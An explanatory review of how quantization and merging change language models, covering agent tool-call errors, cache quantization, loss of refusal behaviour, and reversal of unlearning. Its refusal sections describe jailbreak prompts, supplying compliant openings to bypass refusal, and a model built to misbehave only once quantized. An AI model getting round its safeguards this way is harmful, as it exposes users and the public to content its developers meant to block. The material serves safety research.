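The quick comparison missed the problem because it used text that the original model had written. The quantized model only had to predict each next token of the original's sound reasoning, and never had to continue from its own mistakes. The agent then adjusted the rounding scales using 1,200 long answers that the quantized model had written itself. The final version averaged 79.0% across the four kinds of test, compared with 77.7% for the best public method and 79.8% for the original.

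### How errors add up over many actions

An agent's success depends on how often it makes errors and on how many it can afford. Suppose each tool call fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the job succeeds if at most K of its n calls fail. The chance of success is then

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to k = K

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k calls fail. With ten calls and no errors allowed, this reduces to (1 − p)^10. An error rate of 5% gives 0.95^10, or 60%, and an error rate of 10% gives 35%. If the agent can afford two errors, the same rates give 99% and 93%.

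| Tool calls | Errors allowed | Success at a 5% error rate | Success at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 35% |
| 10 | 2 | 99% | 93% |
| 150 | 10 | 87% | 11% |

Doubling the error rate lowers the success rate by 25 points when every call has to work, but by only 6 when two may fail. A tester who allows two errors could easily miss the difference between these agents. The last row shows that a fixed allowance helps less as the job gets longer. An agent allowed ten errors cannot fail a ten-call job, but over 150 calls an agent that errs 10% of the time would exceed that allowance, making 15 errors on average.

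Real errors are less regular than this. Some are harmless, but a single deleted file can make the whole task fail. Errors also cluster, because an agent that has just made a mistake may repeat it.

### Flat scores and doubled errors on τ²-bench

The 4-bit agent that Jang and colleagues found calling nonexistent tools was working on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by a second language model, and uses tools to look up and change records. Only the agent has tools in the retail domain, but in the telecom domain the customer also has some, such as a speed test on their own phone, and the agent has to ask the customer to run them. At the end of each episode, the software checks whether the records and settings are correct. It stops an episode early if the agent makes ten failed tool calls.

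The researchers tested two Gemma 4 models and two Qwen 3.6 models in both domains, and two Qwen 3.5 models in telecom only, for ten combinations of model and domain. Each domain has 114 tasks, and each agent attempted every task four times, for 456 episodes per combination. They ran each combination with weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The simulated customer stayed at full precision, so a change in the results would come from the agent.

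Quantizing from 16 to 4 bits did not significantly change the final score in any of the ten combinations, and four or five scores rose slightly. Gemma-4-31B's score in the telecom domain fell from 66.7% to 65.4%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

In the logs of the same Gemma-4-31B episodes, the share of the agent's tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% at full precision to 38.3% at 4 bits. The quantized agent also made 29% more calls overall, so the number of such calls rose from 649 to 1,646.

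These were the same failures the original model made, but they happened more often. All but 3 of the 1,646 invalid calls named a tool that the original had also wrongly called. Almost all the tools were real ones on the customer's side, so the agent was trying to run a check on the customer's phone instead of asking the customer to do it. Rounding can change the outcome of a close choice like this.

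The score hardly changed because the agent usually had enough permitted errors left to recover. Quantization raised failed calls from 1.45 to 3.64 per episode, but the recovery rate after a failure was 55% at both precisions. The number of episodes that used up all ten permitted errors rose from 5 to 46, though the original model also failed some of those tasks.

Jang and colleagues then rescored the same episodes more strictly, counting an episode as a success only if the agent had completed it with no more than a set number of failed calls. The gap between the original and the 4-bit copy was 1.3 points with ten failed calls allowed, 7.5 points with five and 16.7 points with two. A new run with a limit of two would be a more direct test than rescoring old episodes, but the results do show how much of the agent's success depended on being able to fail repeatedly.

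In one pair of episodes, a customer abroad could not send picture messages. Both versions found that the phone was on a slow network and told the customer how to change the setting. The original then asked the customer to check whether messages worked. The 4-bit agent instead tried to run the phone's checks itself, repeated the invalid calls until it had made ten errors, and scored zero. In another episode, it made the same invalid call ten times in a row. The formula above assumes that errors are independent, and these were far from independent.

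The large effect appeared in only one of the ten combinations. Qwen-3.5-27B in telecom also got significantly worse, but its rate of invalid calls rose only from 0.26% to 1.21%. The Qwen 3.6 models made almost no invalid calls at either precision. A second Gemma model, a mixture of experts, started with about the same error rate as Gemma-4-31B, but its rate rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%, too little to distinguish from chance. A high error rate at full precision is therefore a reason for caution about quantizing a model, but it does not predict how much worse the model will get. At 8 bits, no combination had a significant rise in errors.

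Checking tool calls with software could prevent most of the damage. In a further run, a program checked each call before carrying it out. If the call was invalid, the program sent the model an error message and asked for a corrected call, up to three times. The 4-bit Gemma agent's invalid calls fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and its score rose to 71.3%, above the original model's 66.7% without the check. The program made no significant difference to the other telecom agents, which had fewer invalid calls to correct.

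The test covers two model families and one benchmark, and the Gemma and Qwen copies used different 4-bit settings. It does not establish how often quantization typically causes errors that the score fails to reveal. It does show that the error rate can double while the score stays flat. Those extra errors can matter when a failed call has consequences, as with a customer-service agent that sends refunds, but they matter less when the agent can try ten times.

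### Coding agents

A quantized agent can also match the original model's score while solving the problems differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen2.5-Coder models and Mistral's Devstral-Small on 115 programming-contest problems, with three attempts at each. The agents could run their code up to five times per problem and revise it before submitting. None of the 4-bit copies lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy.

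The smallest Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, succeeded in 27 of 345 attempts at full precision and 25 with 4-bit AWQ weights. At full precision, it submitted 17 of its successful programs without running them and 10 after at least one test run. With AWQ, it tested all 25 before submitting them. A GPTQ copy shifted the same way, with 3 untested solutions and 20 tested ones.

The quantized model ran its code more often even on problems that both versions solved, which suggests that at least part of the shift is a greater tendency to run code, rather than a way of making up for lost skill. Either way, the quantized model now depends on having somewhere to run code. Devstral changed in the opposite direction, making valid tool calls on 8.7% of problems at full precision and on 1.2% with GPTQ. Its failures shifted from crashes towards wrong answers and programs that ran too slowly.

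These are older, small models working near the limit of their ability, so the test has little power to detect lost accuracy. The researchers left out the hardest category because every version failed every problem in it. The largest Qwen model's solve rate fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, a loss of almost a quarter of its solutions, but the drop was just short of statistical significance.

Current models can handle much longer jobs, such as the 113 software engineering tasks in DeepSWE, which take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes each on average. Kim (2026) reports in *NariQ* that NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B solves at least as many of these tasks as the original. Unsloth published results for the same model in which a file with 4.16 bits per weight solved 90% as many tasks as the original and one with 3.80 bits solved 93%. In these results, quantizing to around 4 bits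 reduced the number of tasks solved by at most about a tenth.

Below that, short tests become misleading. One 3-bit copy scored 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the original's 97.7%, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. AIME answers can also run to thousands of tokens, so token count alone does not explain the difference. An agent has to write exact commands, read long tool outputs and keep track of what it has already changed.

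Kim suspected that part of the problem came from how people prepare 3-bit copies. They often calibrate on short pieces of web text, which look nothing like an agent's session. Kim instead used recorded sessions of the original model and counted errors only on tokens the model had written, because much of a session is files and tool outputs that the agent doesn't have to produce.

The resulting copies solved 47 tasks at 3.0 bits per weight and 46 at 2.5, compared with 44 for the original. At 2.0 bits, they solved only 33. Each agent had one attempt per task, so the small lead over the original is probably noise. The 2.5-bit file is 8.4 gigabytes, small enough to fit on many gaming graphics cards.

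The new calibration data accounts for only part of the improvement. Kim also used a more efficient way of encoding the weights, which by itself made the copy's probabilities about three times closer to the original's than an earlier method did. Later changes to the calibration and to the distribution of bits brought almost as large an improvement again. The choice of data also affected performance outside coding. An early 2-bit copy tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding mathematics, science and general conversation raised that to 86.0%. A file tuned for programming may therefore work less well for other tasks, such as bookkeeping.

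### Long contexts and running memory

Long tasks also fill the model's context, the text it can draw on, and long contexts are hard even for unmodified models. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median model's accuracy on questions about documents fell by 10.4 points when the context grew from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. A quantized copy that does badly on a long document may therefore be no worse than its original, and finding out requires testing both at the same length.

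Quantizing the weights does not seem to do more damage as the context fills up, at least on τ²-bench. Jang and colleagues compared invalid calls at different points in the conversation. The 4-bit Gemma agent made between 1.3 and 2.0 times as many as the original at every stage, and the ratio did not rise steadily towards the end. Their agents kept the attention cache at 16 bits.

Quantizing the cache is riskier. For every earlier token, the cache holds a key, which the model uses to find relevant text, and a value, which carries the content it retrieves. *OSCAR* (2026) separately rounded the keys and values to 2 bits after 64,000 tokens of text in Qwen3-8B. Rounding the values raised perplexity only from 8.217 to 8.218, while rounding the keys raised it to 23.3. A small error in a value makes the retrieved content less precise, but an error in a key can make the model retrieve the wrong passage.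 According to *ZenMargin* (2026), this can happen because the best match often scores only slightly higher than the next one in the parts of the network that look up distant text.

The accuracy lost to cache quantization grows with context length, but better methods avoid much of the loss. *D-Quant* (2026) tested cache quantization on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks. With 128,000 tokens of context, Qwen3-8B scored 57.1% under the strongest earlier low-bit method and 70.9% under a new method that uses 2.26 bits per value. Averaged over all lengths, the new method scored 86.5%, compared with 87.3% for a 16-bit cache.

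Results on larger, newer models look even better, though the tests are easier. With the 2-bit method from *OSCAR*, MiniMax-M2.7 found a single fact hidden in 128,000 tokens every time, and GLM-4.7 found it 97.2% of the time. Both models scored the same with a 16-bit cache. A task that a model always gets right with a 16-bit cache can reveal a breakdown at 2 bits, but passing it is weak evidence that the model can still combine facts from many places.

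Some current models have another kind of memory that accumulates errors. Qwen3.8-27B replaces part of its attention cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size table of numbers that the model updates after every token. If the software rounds this state each time it stores it, the error from one step carries over into the next. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, write the total error after step t as

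E(t) = A(t) × E(t − 1) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is the new rounding error and A(t) describes how much of the old state the model keeps. Suppose, as a worst case, that every step adds an error of the same size in the same direction. If the model keeps 90% of its memory at each step, the total levels off at 10 times the error of a single step. If it keeps 99%, the total levels off at 100 times. The parts of the network that remember longest are therefore the most exposed.

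Simple 8-bit rounding of this state lowered Qwen3.8-27B's average score by 1.5 points on short-answer tasks and 8.7 points on long reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell much further on long reasoning, from 70.2% to 36.5%. The weights were at full precision in these tests, so a file's bit count doesn't show whether a model has this problem. The serving software that Yao and colleagues used keeps the state at 32 bits by default. Their method, which gives more bits to longer-lived parts of the state, matched Qwen3.8-27B's full-precision average with about 6 bits per number.

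### Why the studies disagree

The most negative results on quantized agents come from *Towards Efficient Agents*, a Huawei technical report by Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2025). An 8-bit agent generated tokens 45% faster than the 16-bit version, but it retried 3.5 times as often. The average time to a solution rose from 50 seconds to 85, and the success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.7%. If these results are right, quantization can make an agent slower to finish tasks as well as less reliable.

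The result deserves little weight on its own. The report does not name the model and identifies the benchmark only as HLE. If that stands for Humanity's Last Exam, a success rate of 88.2% is far above what leading models scored in 2025. The comparison also used 8 bits for both weights and activations, while the 8-bit agents on τ²-bench, which showed no significant damage, had 16-bit activations. The idea that retries can cancel out a gain in speed is still sound, since the 4-bit Gemma agent made 29% more tool calls per episode for the same score.

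Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers set up and score their tests. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) made one tool call fail temporarily and checked whether agents running 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B recovered. The agents worked on twenty order-management tasks under five sets of instructions. On the tasks that both Qwen copies could complete when no tool call failed, the 4-bit copy's recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher than the 8-bit copy's under one set of instructions and 35 points lower under another.

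The scoring method alone could reverse the result. Under one set of instructions, the 8-bit Llama completed 19 of the 20 tasks when nothing failed, and the 4-bit copy completed 10. When Hu scored each copy on the tasks it could normally do, the 4-bit copy recovered from failures 17.5 points more often, but it was tested on fewer tasks. The two copies did equally well on the nine tasks that both could do. When all 20 tasks counted, the 8-bit copy led by 28.3 points, but that lead depended on accepting unfinished calculations such as "200.0 * 0.5", which the 8-bit copy often submitted as answers. The 4-bit copy led by 15 points under a stricter scoring program that required a plain number.

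Twenty tasks and two older models are not enough to establish which precision recovers better, but the results show that a difference of 20 or 30 points in a small test of agents may come from the instructions or the scoring program. The τ²-bench study is more reliable because it ran 456 episodes per agent and the same failures recurred hundreds of times, though its evidence still comes from a single strongly affected model.

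Time limits can even favour the quantized copy. In *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (2026), a blog post on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the 5-bit and 8-bit files outscored the 16-bit file in the same format, probably because fewer of their attempts ran out of time. Rounding had not made the model more capable, but the faster copies finished jobs on that machine that the slower 16-bit file did not.

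## Refusal behaviour after quantization

A quantized copy can match its original on exams, long reasoning and agent tasks and still answer requests that the original refused, because those benchmarks don't measure refusals. Researchers who have measured refusals disagree about whether 4-bit copies refuse less often, more often or about as often as the originals. Much of the disagreement arises because they tested different copies and scored the replies differently.

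### Why refusal might be easier to damage

A model has less room to correct an early mistake when it should refuse a request than when it is doing a long calculation, because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B, at full precision, a set of harmful requests. The model produced harmful content for 6.4% of them when it wrote the whole reply itself, and for 29.0% when Kaya supplied the first two tokens of a compliant answer.

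Rounding mostly changes a model's output when two options are nearly tied, so it should mainly weaken refusals of borderline or disguised requests, where a refusing opening is only slightly more likely than a compliant one. Razan and Shivam, whose work Kaya cites, found that quantization broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model.

Quantization methods also do nothing specific to preserve refusal. GPTQ, for example, minimizes the change in each layer's output on ordinary sample text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this is the wrong target because safety training changes a few of a model's token probabilities a lot and leaves most of them alone. A quantized model can therefore closely match the original on ordinary text and still lose some of the effect of safety training.

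### An audit of 51 model versions

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good quality scores can justify skipping a safety test. The audit covers six models with one to seven billion parameters (two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, plus Mistral-7B and Phi-2). It compares 51 versions of them, made up of a baseline for each model, 34 GGUF copies, five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. Every version answered the same quality and safety prompts. Kadadekar scored the answers to the quality prompts for coherence and similarity to reference answers. The safety prompts included plainly harmful requests.

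A row counts as a "hidden danger" if quality stayed within two points of the baseline, or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Nine rows met that definition.

| Format | Copies | Hidden-danger rows | Largest change in refusal rate, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
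| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

In the audit's main measure, refusal fell by 68 points in the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, 62 in its AWQ copy and 55 in the GPTQ copy of Phi-2. It fell by 12 to 23 points in the other six hidden-danger rows. Refusal barely changed in the 5-bit and 4-bit GGUF copies, although one of the six 4-bit files failed Kadadekar's full set of checks. Quality did not predict even whether safety would rise or fall. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

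The largest drops call for some caution. Quality rose by more than eight points in both 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which is not what rounding the weights would be expected to do. Kadadekar also ran the GGUF files in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ copies, so the differences between formats may partly reflect something other than the weights, such as how each program formatted the prompts.

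The results also depend on how refusals are counted. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and using it left every hidden-danger row in that category. But for one Mistral copy, the first judge and a keyword search differed by 65 points. The 3-bit hidden-danger row lost 13.6 points on the main measure. Under the judge's labels, no 3-bit GGUF copy changed by more than 8.2 points, so that row would have missed the ten-point threshold. No human checked the labels, and all the prompts were single messages in English.

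Kadadekar also built a screen based on the wording of refusals. A model with stable refusals tends to open them with the same phrase. In the damaged copies the openings became more varied and the refusals longer: those of the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B grew by 68 tokens on average. The screen combines four such changes into one score:

R = Σ w(i) × φ(i)

Here φ(i) is the size of change i, scaled between 0 and 1, and w(i) is its weight, which is larger the more closely that change tracked lost refusals. The four changes are in the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals, the overall variety of openings, and the average length. A cutoff of 0.10 flagged all nine hidden-danger rows and one near miss, and left 23 of the 45 quantized copies in the low-risk group.

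Kadadekar set the screen's weights and cutoff using these same copies, so it may do worse on others. The screen also saves little work, because computing it requires both versions' replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies could count the refusals directly.

### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya asked whether such changes come from the particular rounding error in a quantized copy or whether any equally large disturbance of the weights would cause them. The study covers three models with three to four billion parameters each. Kaya set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

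In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to 562 harmful requests. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content for 24.2% of them, compared with 18.0% for the original. In the other test, the model wrote the whole reply to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past refusal. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of these prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Each of these models shifted in only one of the two tests, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either.

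The quantized copy of Llama refused more jailbreaks than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5%). It had not become better at recognizing harm, though someone who counted only refused jailbreaks would have recorded an improvement in safety.

To find the cause, Kaya built full-precision models with the weights W + a × E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the difference between the 4-bit weights and W. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit weights, and this model showed both shifts, so they come from the changed weights and not from the 4-bit software. Setting a to −1 moves every weight just as far in the opposite direction. Kaya also shuffled the errors within each group of weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size.

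| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Positive numbers mean more compliance. The real error pushed Llama towards refusal, and the shift grew with the size of the error. Among the control errors of the same size, the mirrored one pushed Llama towards compliance, and the effects of the six shuffled and random ones nearly cancelled out. The direction of the shift therefore depends mainly on which weights the software happened to round up or down.

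The overall findings are better supported than the individual numbers. Neither mirrored result differs significantly from zero, though both differ clearly from the real error's result. Individual random errors shifted Llama's result by as much as 7.3 points in one direction and 6.5 in the other. The three shuffled errors alone produced an average shift about half as large as the real error did in Llama, so part of its tendency to refuse more may not depend on the exact pattern of the error.

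An ordinary quality check could easily miss these changes. With half the rounding error, Llama gave each token of the original model's harmless replies only about 0.5% less probability, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. Bits per weight didn't reliably predict the changes either. At 5 bits per weight, one copy of Qwen2.5-3B became 4.1 points more compliant, while a Q4_K_M file of the same model showed no significant shift.

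Kaya also examined the models' activations. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, so that moving them along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse. The real rounding error shifted both models' activations along that direction in the expected way, but the same shift appeared in several copies whose behaviour had not changed. Kadadekar found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this was true in safe and dangerous copies alike. Neither measurement can therefore replace testing the models' replies.

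### Why the audits disagree

Kaya's experiment explains part of the disagreement. Every quantization method leaves its own pattern of errors, so two auditors can test the same model at the same bit width and get different results. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of methods reversed between two models. On a set of difficult safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 93.1% of the time at full precision, 93.3% with the 4-bit method QUIK and 89.5% with AWQ. Mistral-7B scored 84.8% at full precision, 76.4% with QUIK and 83.1% with AWQ.

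Safety tests also measure different abilities. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. Human raters judged 58.7% of its answers safe, compared with 90.6% for the original, yet both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about harmful situations. A model can pick the responsible answer from a list and still write a harmful one on request, so a stable SafetyBench score is poor evidence that a quantized model still refuses harmful requests.

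Broken copies can also make safety scores misleading. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that one quantization method left Gemma-7B producing invalid output for 99.8% of harmful prompts. That copy gave no safe or unsafe answers, so it would rank first if an auditor counted unsafe answers and last if the auditor counted safe ones. The intact AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same model stayed within one percentage point of its original 92.9% rate of safe answers.

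Even careful labels can differ when replies are unfinished. Kaya stopped each reply at 128 tokens, when many had only begun to comply. The AI judge estimated Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 6.2 points, while Kaya, labelling the replies without knowing which copy wrote each one, estimated it at 19.4, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 33.

An unsuitable baseline can exaggerate the effect of quantization. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that harmful requests succeeded 0.3% of the time on the original Llama-2-7B and 42.4% of the time on a 4-bit AWQ copy. But they varied how the software sampled tokens when testing the copy, which weakens refusal even without quantization. Harmful requests to the original succeeded 25.1% of the time when it was tested the same way. Quantization therefore accounts for about 17 of the 42 percentage points, which is still a substantial increase.

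These changes are all accidental, but someone can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once it is quantized.

### Unlearned material that comes back

Some developers try to remove knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. Machine unlearning trains a finished model further so that it stops reproducing chosen material, such as private records, copyrighted books or dangerous technical knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights can reverse this. With unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

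Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.05 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.020 to 0.015. Both values round to 0.00, so the quantized weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because small changes normally survive it on average. If the levels are 0.05 apart and unlearning moves many weights by 0.005, about one in ten of those weights will shift by a full level, so the average change is still 0.005. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) makes this argument and traces much of the problem to the software that did the unlearning.

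Two widely used training programs, including the one behind the original finding, store the weights in 16 bits and round them after every training step. A typical step changes a weight by about 0.00001. Near a weight of 0.3, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.002 apart, so rounding removes the change. Near 0.001, they are about 0.000008 apart, so the change is kept. In these programs, 83% to 95% of the weights never moved, and almost all the unlearning was in weights close to zero. Some 4-bit formats round nearly all such weights to zero or a few tiny values, which erases the unlearning.

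Yuan and Yuan then changed only the training software's rounding, making it round up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct, so that small steps can add up. They measured how closely Llama-2-7B's continuations of news articles matched the real text. A model that has never seen the articles scores about 20. After conversion to 4-bit floating point, a partly unlearned model's score rose from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary rounding, while a comparable model's score rose only from 10.8 to 12.8 with random rounding.

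The quantization format also matters. GPTQ with groups of 128 weights brought back little of the text, while GPTQ with one scale per channel brought back much more, though Yuan and Yuan ran that comparison only once. Using random rounding as a repair can make a model forget things it should keep if the training settings stay the same, so developers have to retune the training.

Most of this evidence concerns memorized news, novels and invented biographies. Hazardous knowledge did not return in the same way. After Yuan and Yuan applied unlearning to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in Zephyr-7B, the model answered 34.0% of test questions correctly before 4-bit quantization and 33.4% after. *KUDA* (2026) also reports little change on hazardous knowledge after quantizing models unlearned with its method. Recovering a memorized passage may differ from recovering a usable skill, so the results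 for books don't establish whether quantization restores dangerous knowledge.

Other proposed repairs make the unlearning more likely to survive rounding. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) train the model until its output scores on the unwanted material differ from the original's by at least half a rounding step. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) apply the unlearning through a LoRA to make the changes larger and more concentrated. But LoRA alone does not reliably solve the problem. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on Llama-3-8B using LoRA with 4-bit weights, and none achieved strong forgetting, good general ability and resistance to quantization together. They found no recovery of the unlearned material at 8 bits.

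*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports more encouraging results. With its unlearning method, two of four measures of remaining knowledge did not rise after 4-bit quantization, and the other two rose by 4.7 and 9.4 points. With an older method in the same comparison, one measure rose from 0 to 71.3.

### Protecting refusal during quantization

Since ordinary quantization aims only to reproduce the original's outputs, Wee and colleagues changed the aim. They compare the quantized model with two others: the finished chat model, and the pretrained model from before it learned to refuse. Their method minimizes

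L = D(chat) − α × D(pretrained)

where D(chat) is the quantized model's distance from the chat model's most likely tokens. D(pretrained) is its distance from the pretrained model on the tokens where safety and instruction training changed the probabilities most, and α sets how much that second distance counts. The software adjusts how it rescales the weights before rounding, so nobody has to retrain the model or collect safety examples.

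Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench when this method quantized its weights and activations to 4 bits, compared with 57.5% under the best standard method and 62.6% at full precision. The gain on Qwen2-7B was only 0.3 points. SafetyBench barely measures refusal, but Wee and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Qwen2-7B, and the copy quantized with their method resisted them better than the other quantized copies did.

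Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, identifies the weights that matter most for safety and treats them separately. One version keeps those weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. Under one of the varied sampling settings, harmful requests succeeded 29.8% of the time with the original Llama-2-7B, 37.1% with the AWQ copy and 30.6% with the protected copy. The protection may undo much of the memory saving. By default, the method treats 60% of the weights as critical, and if the protected copy used that default, it would average about 11 bits per weight rather than 4.

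Another version retrains the copy after quantization, using pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the copy, and trains it to favour the original's. For a copy made with QLoRA, a method that combines quantization with LoRA training, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 42.3% to 2.4%. Standard preference training on the same pairs also reached 2.4%, but took 3.8 hours of GPU time instead of 1.2. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the pairs, and selecting which weights to train mainly saves time.

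Quantization can restore refusal behaviour that fine-tuning has damaged. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) describes a method that keeps the base model intact and compresses only the changes that fine-tuning made. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this restored much of the original safety behaviour but somewhat weakened the skills that fine-tuning had added.

### Few tests on large current models

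Almost all of these results come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, many of them two or three years old. The main exception is Yuan and Yuan's work on Qwen3.8-27B, which retrained only four of the model's 64 layers. With ordinary rounding, the model hardly forgot anything, so there was little for quantization to bring back. With random rounding, the probability of the unwanted answers fell from 59.9% to 8.4%, and was 9.0% after 4-bit quantization. Yuan and Yuan did not test mixtures of experts, models with 70 billion parameters or more, or the NVFP4 format.

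Larger models might retain their refusal behaviour better after quantization, as they do their general ability. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantization made attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model succeed 3.0 to 4.4 points more often, while attacks on a 13-billion-parameter model succeeded slightly less often. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Kaya's results give another reason not to assume one. Of the three models in that study, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least accuracy in predicting text at 4 bits, but its response to jailbreaks changed the most.

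## Merging: what averaging weights keeps and loses

Unlike a quantized copy, which is meant to stay close to one original, a merged model is made from several parent models and usually matches none of them, so no parent's test results apply to it directly. It may combine the parents' skills, dilute them or stop working altogether. The result depends largely on how far the parents have moved from their shared base model.

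### What counts as a merge

Suppose three people fine-tune the same 31-billion-parameter model, one for accounting, one for medical notes and one for Spanish. A merge combines the weights at each position across the three models, usually with some kind of average. The merged model is the same size as each of the three and runs just as fast.

An ensemble runs all three models on every request and combines their outputs, so it needs three times the memory and computation of a single model. A routing system sends each request to only one model but still has to store all three. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to combine models, excludes ensembles and routing from its definition of merging because both still need the source models when they run.

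A mixture of experts is a single network too, but developers normally train its router and experts together. Some hobbyists also stack layers from different models, such as twenty layers of one on top of thirty from another. Stacking copies the weights unchanged into a deeper network, where some layers receive input from a layer they weren't trained with.

### Why averaging works between related models

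The average of two good sets of weights may not be good, because a network multiplies its weights together across many layers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why the average often works when both models come from the same base. Each possible set of weights can be pictured as a point on a map, where height is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Pretraining brings the model into a wide valley. Fine-tuning usually moves it only a short distance, so two fine-tunes of one base tend to stay in the same valley. The ground between them is then low, including at their average, which is the midpoint of the straight line connecting them.

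Researchers can check this by mixing two models in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. The height of the barrier between them is

B = max L(θ(α)) − max(L(θ1), L(θ2)), with θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ1 + α × θ2

where θ1 and θ2 are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and α runs from 0 to 1. If B is close to zero, no mixture is much worse than the worse parent. Song and Zheng also give an upper limit on what averaging can cost two fully trained models:

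L(average) − (L(θ1) + L(θ2)) / 2 ≤ (C / 8) × ‖θ1 − θ2‖²

Here C describes how sharply the loss can curve. If the distance between the models doubles, the possible damage quadruples, though the actual damage may be much smaller.

Averaging fails between models that different developers trained from scratch, even if they have the same architecture. The units within a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with the weights that lead in and out, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer has thousands of units, and two separately trained models are very unlikely to arrange them the same way. The seventh unit might respond to dates in one model and to currencies in the other, and averaging their weights gives a unit that does neither job well. Fine-tunes of the same base model avoid this problem because they inherit its order.

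Some methods first match units by what they do, then average their weights. Models with different architectures or tokenizers are even harder to merge because their weights have no matching positions. Cai and colleagues list this as an open problem. People usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model.

### Averaging, task arithmetic and sign election

The usual methods differ in how they combine the changes that fine-tuning made. Let W(0) be the weights of the base model and W(i) those of fine-tune i. The task vector is τ(i) = W(i) − W(0). Plain averaging of n models gives

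W = (1/n) × Σ W(i) = W(0) + (1/n) × Σ τ(i)

Task arithmetic lets the user choose how strongly to apply the changes:

W = W(0) + λ × Σ τ(i)

With λ = 1/n, the merge is a plain average. Users can also give each task vector its own multiplier. A negative multiplier moves the weights away from what that fine-tune learned, and people use this to make a model forget something.

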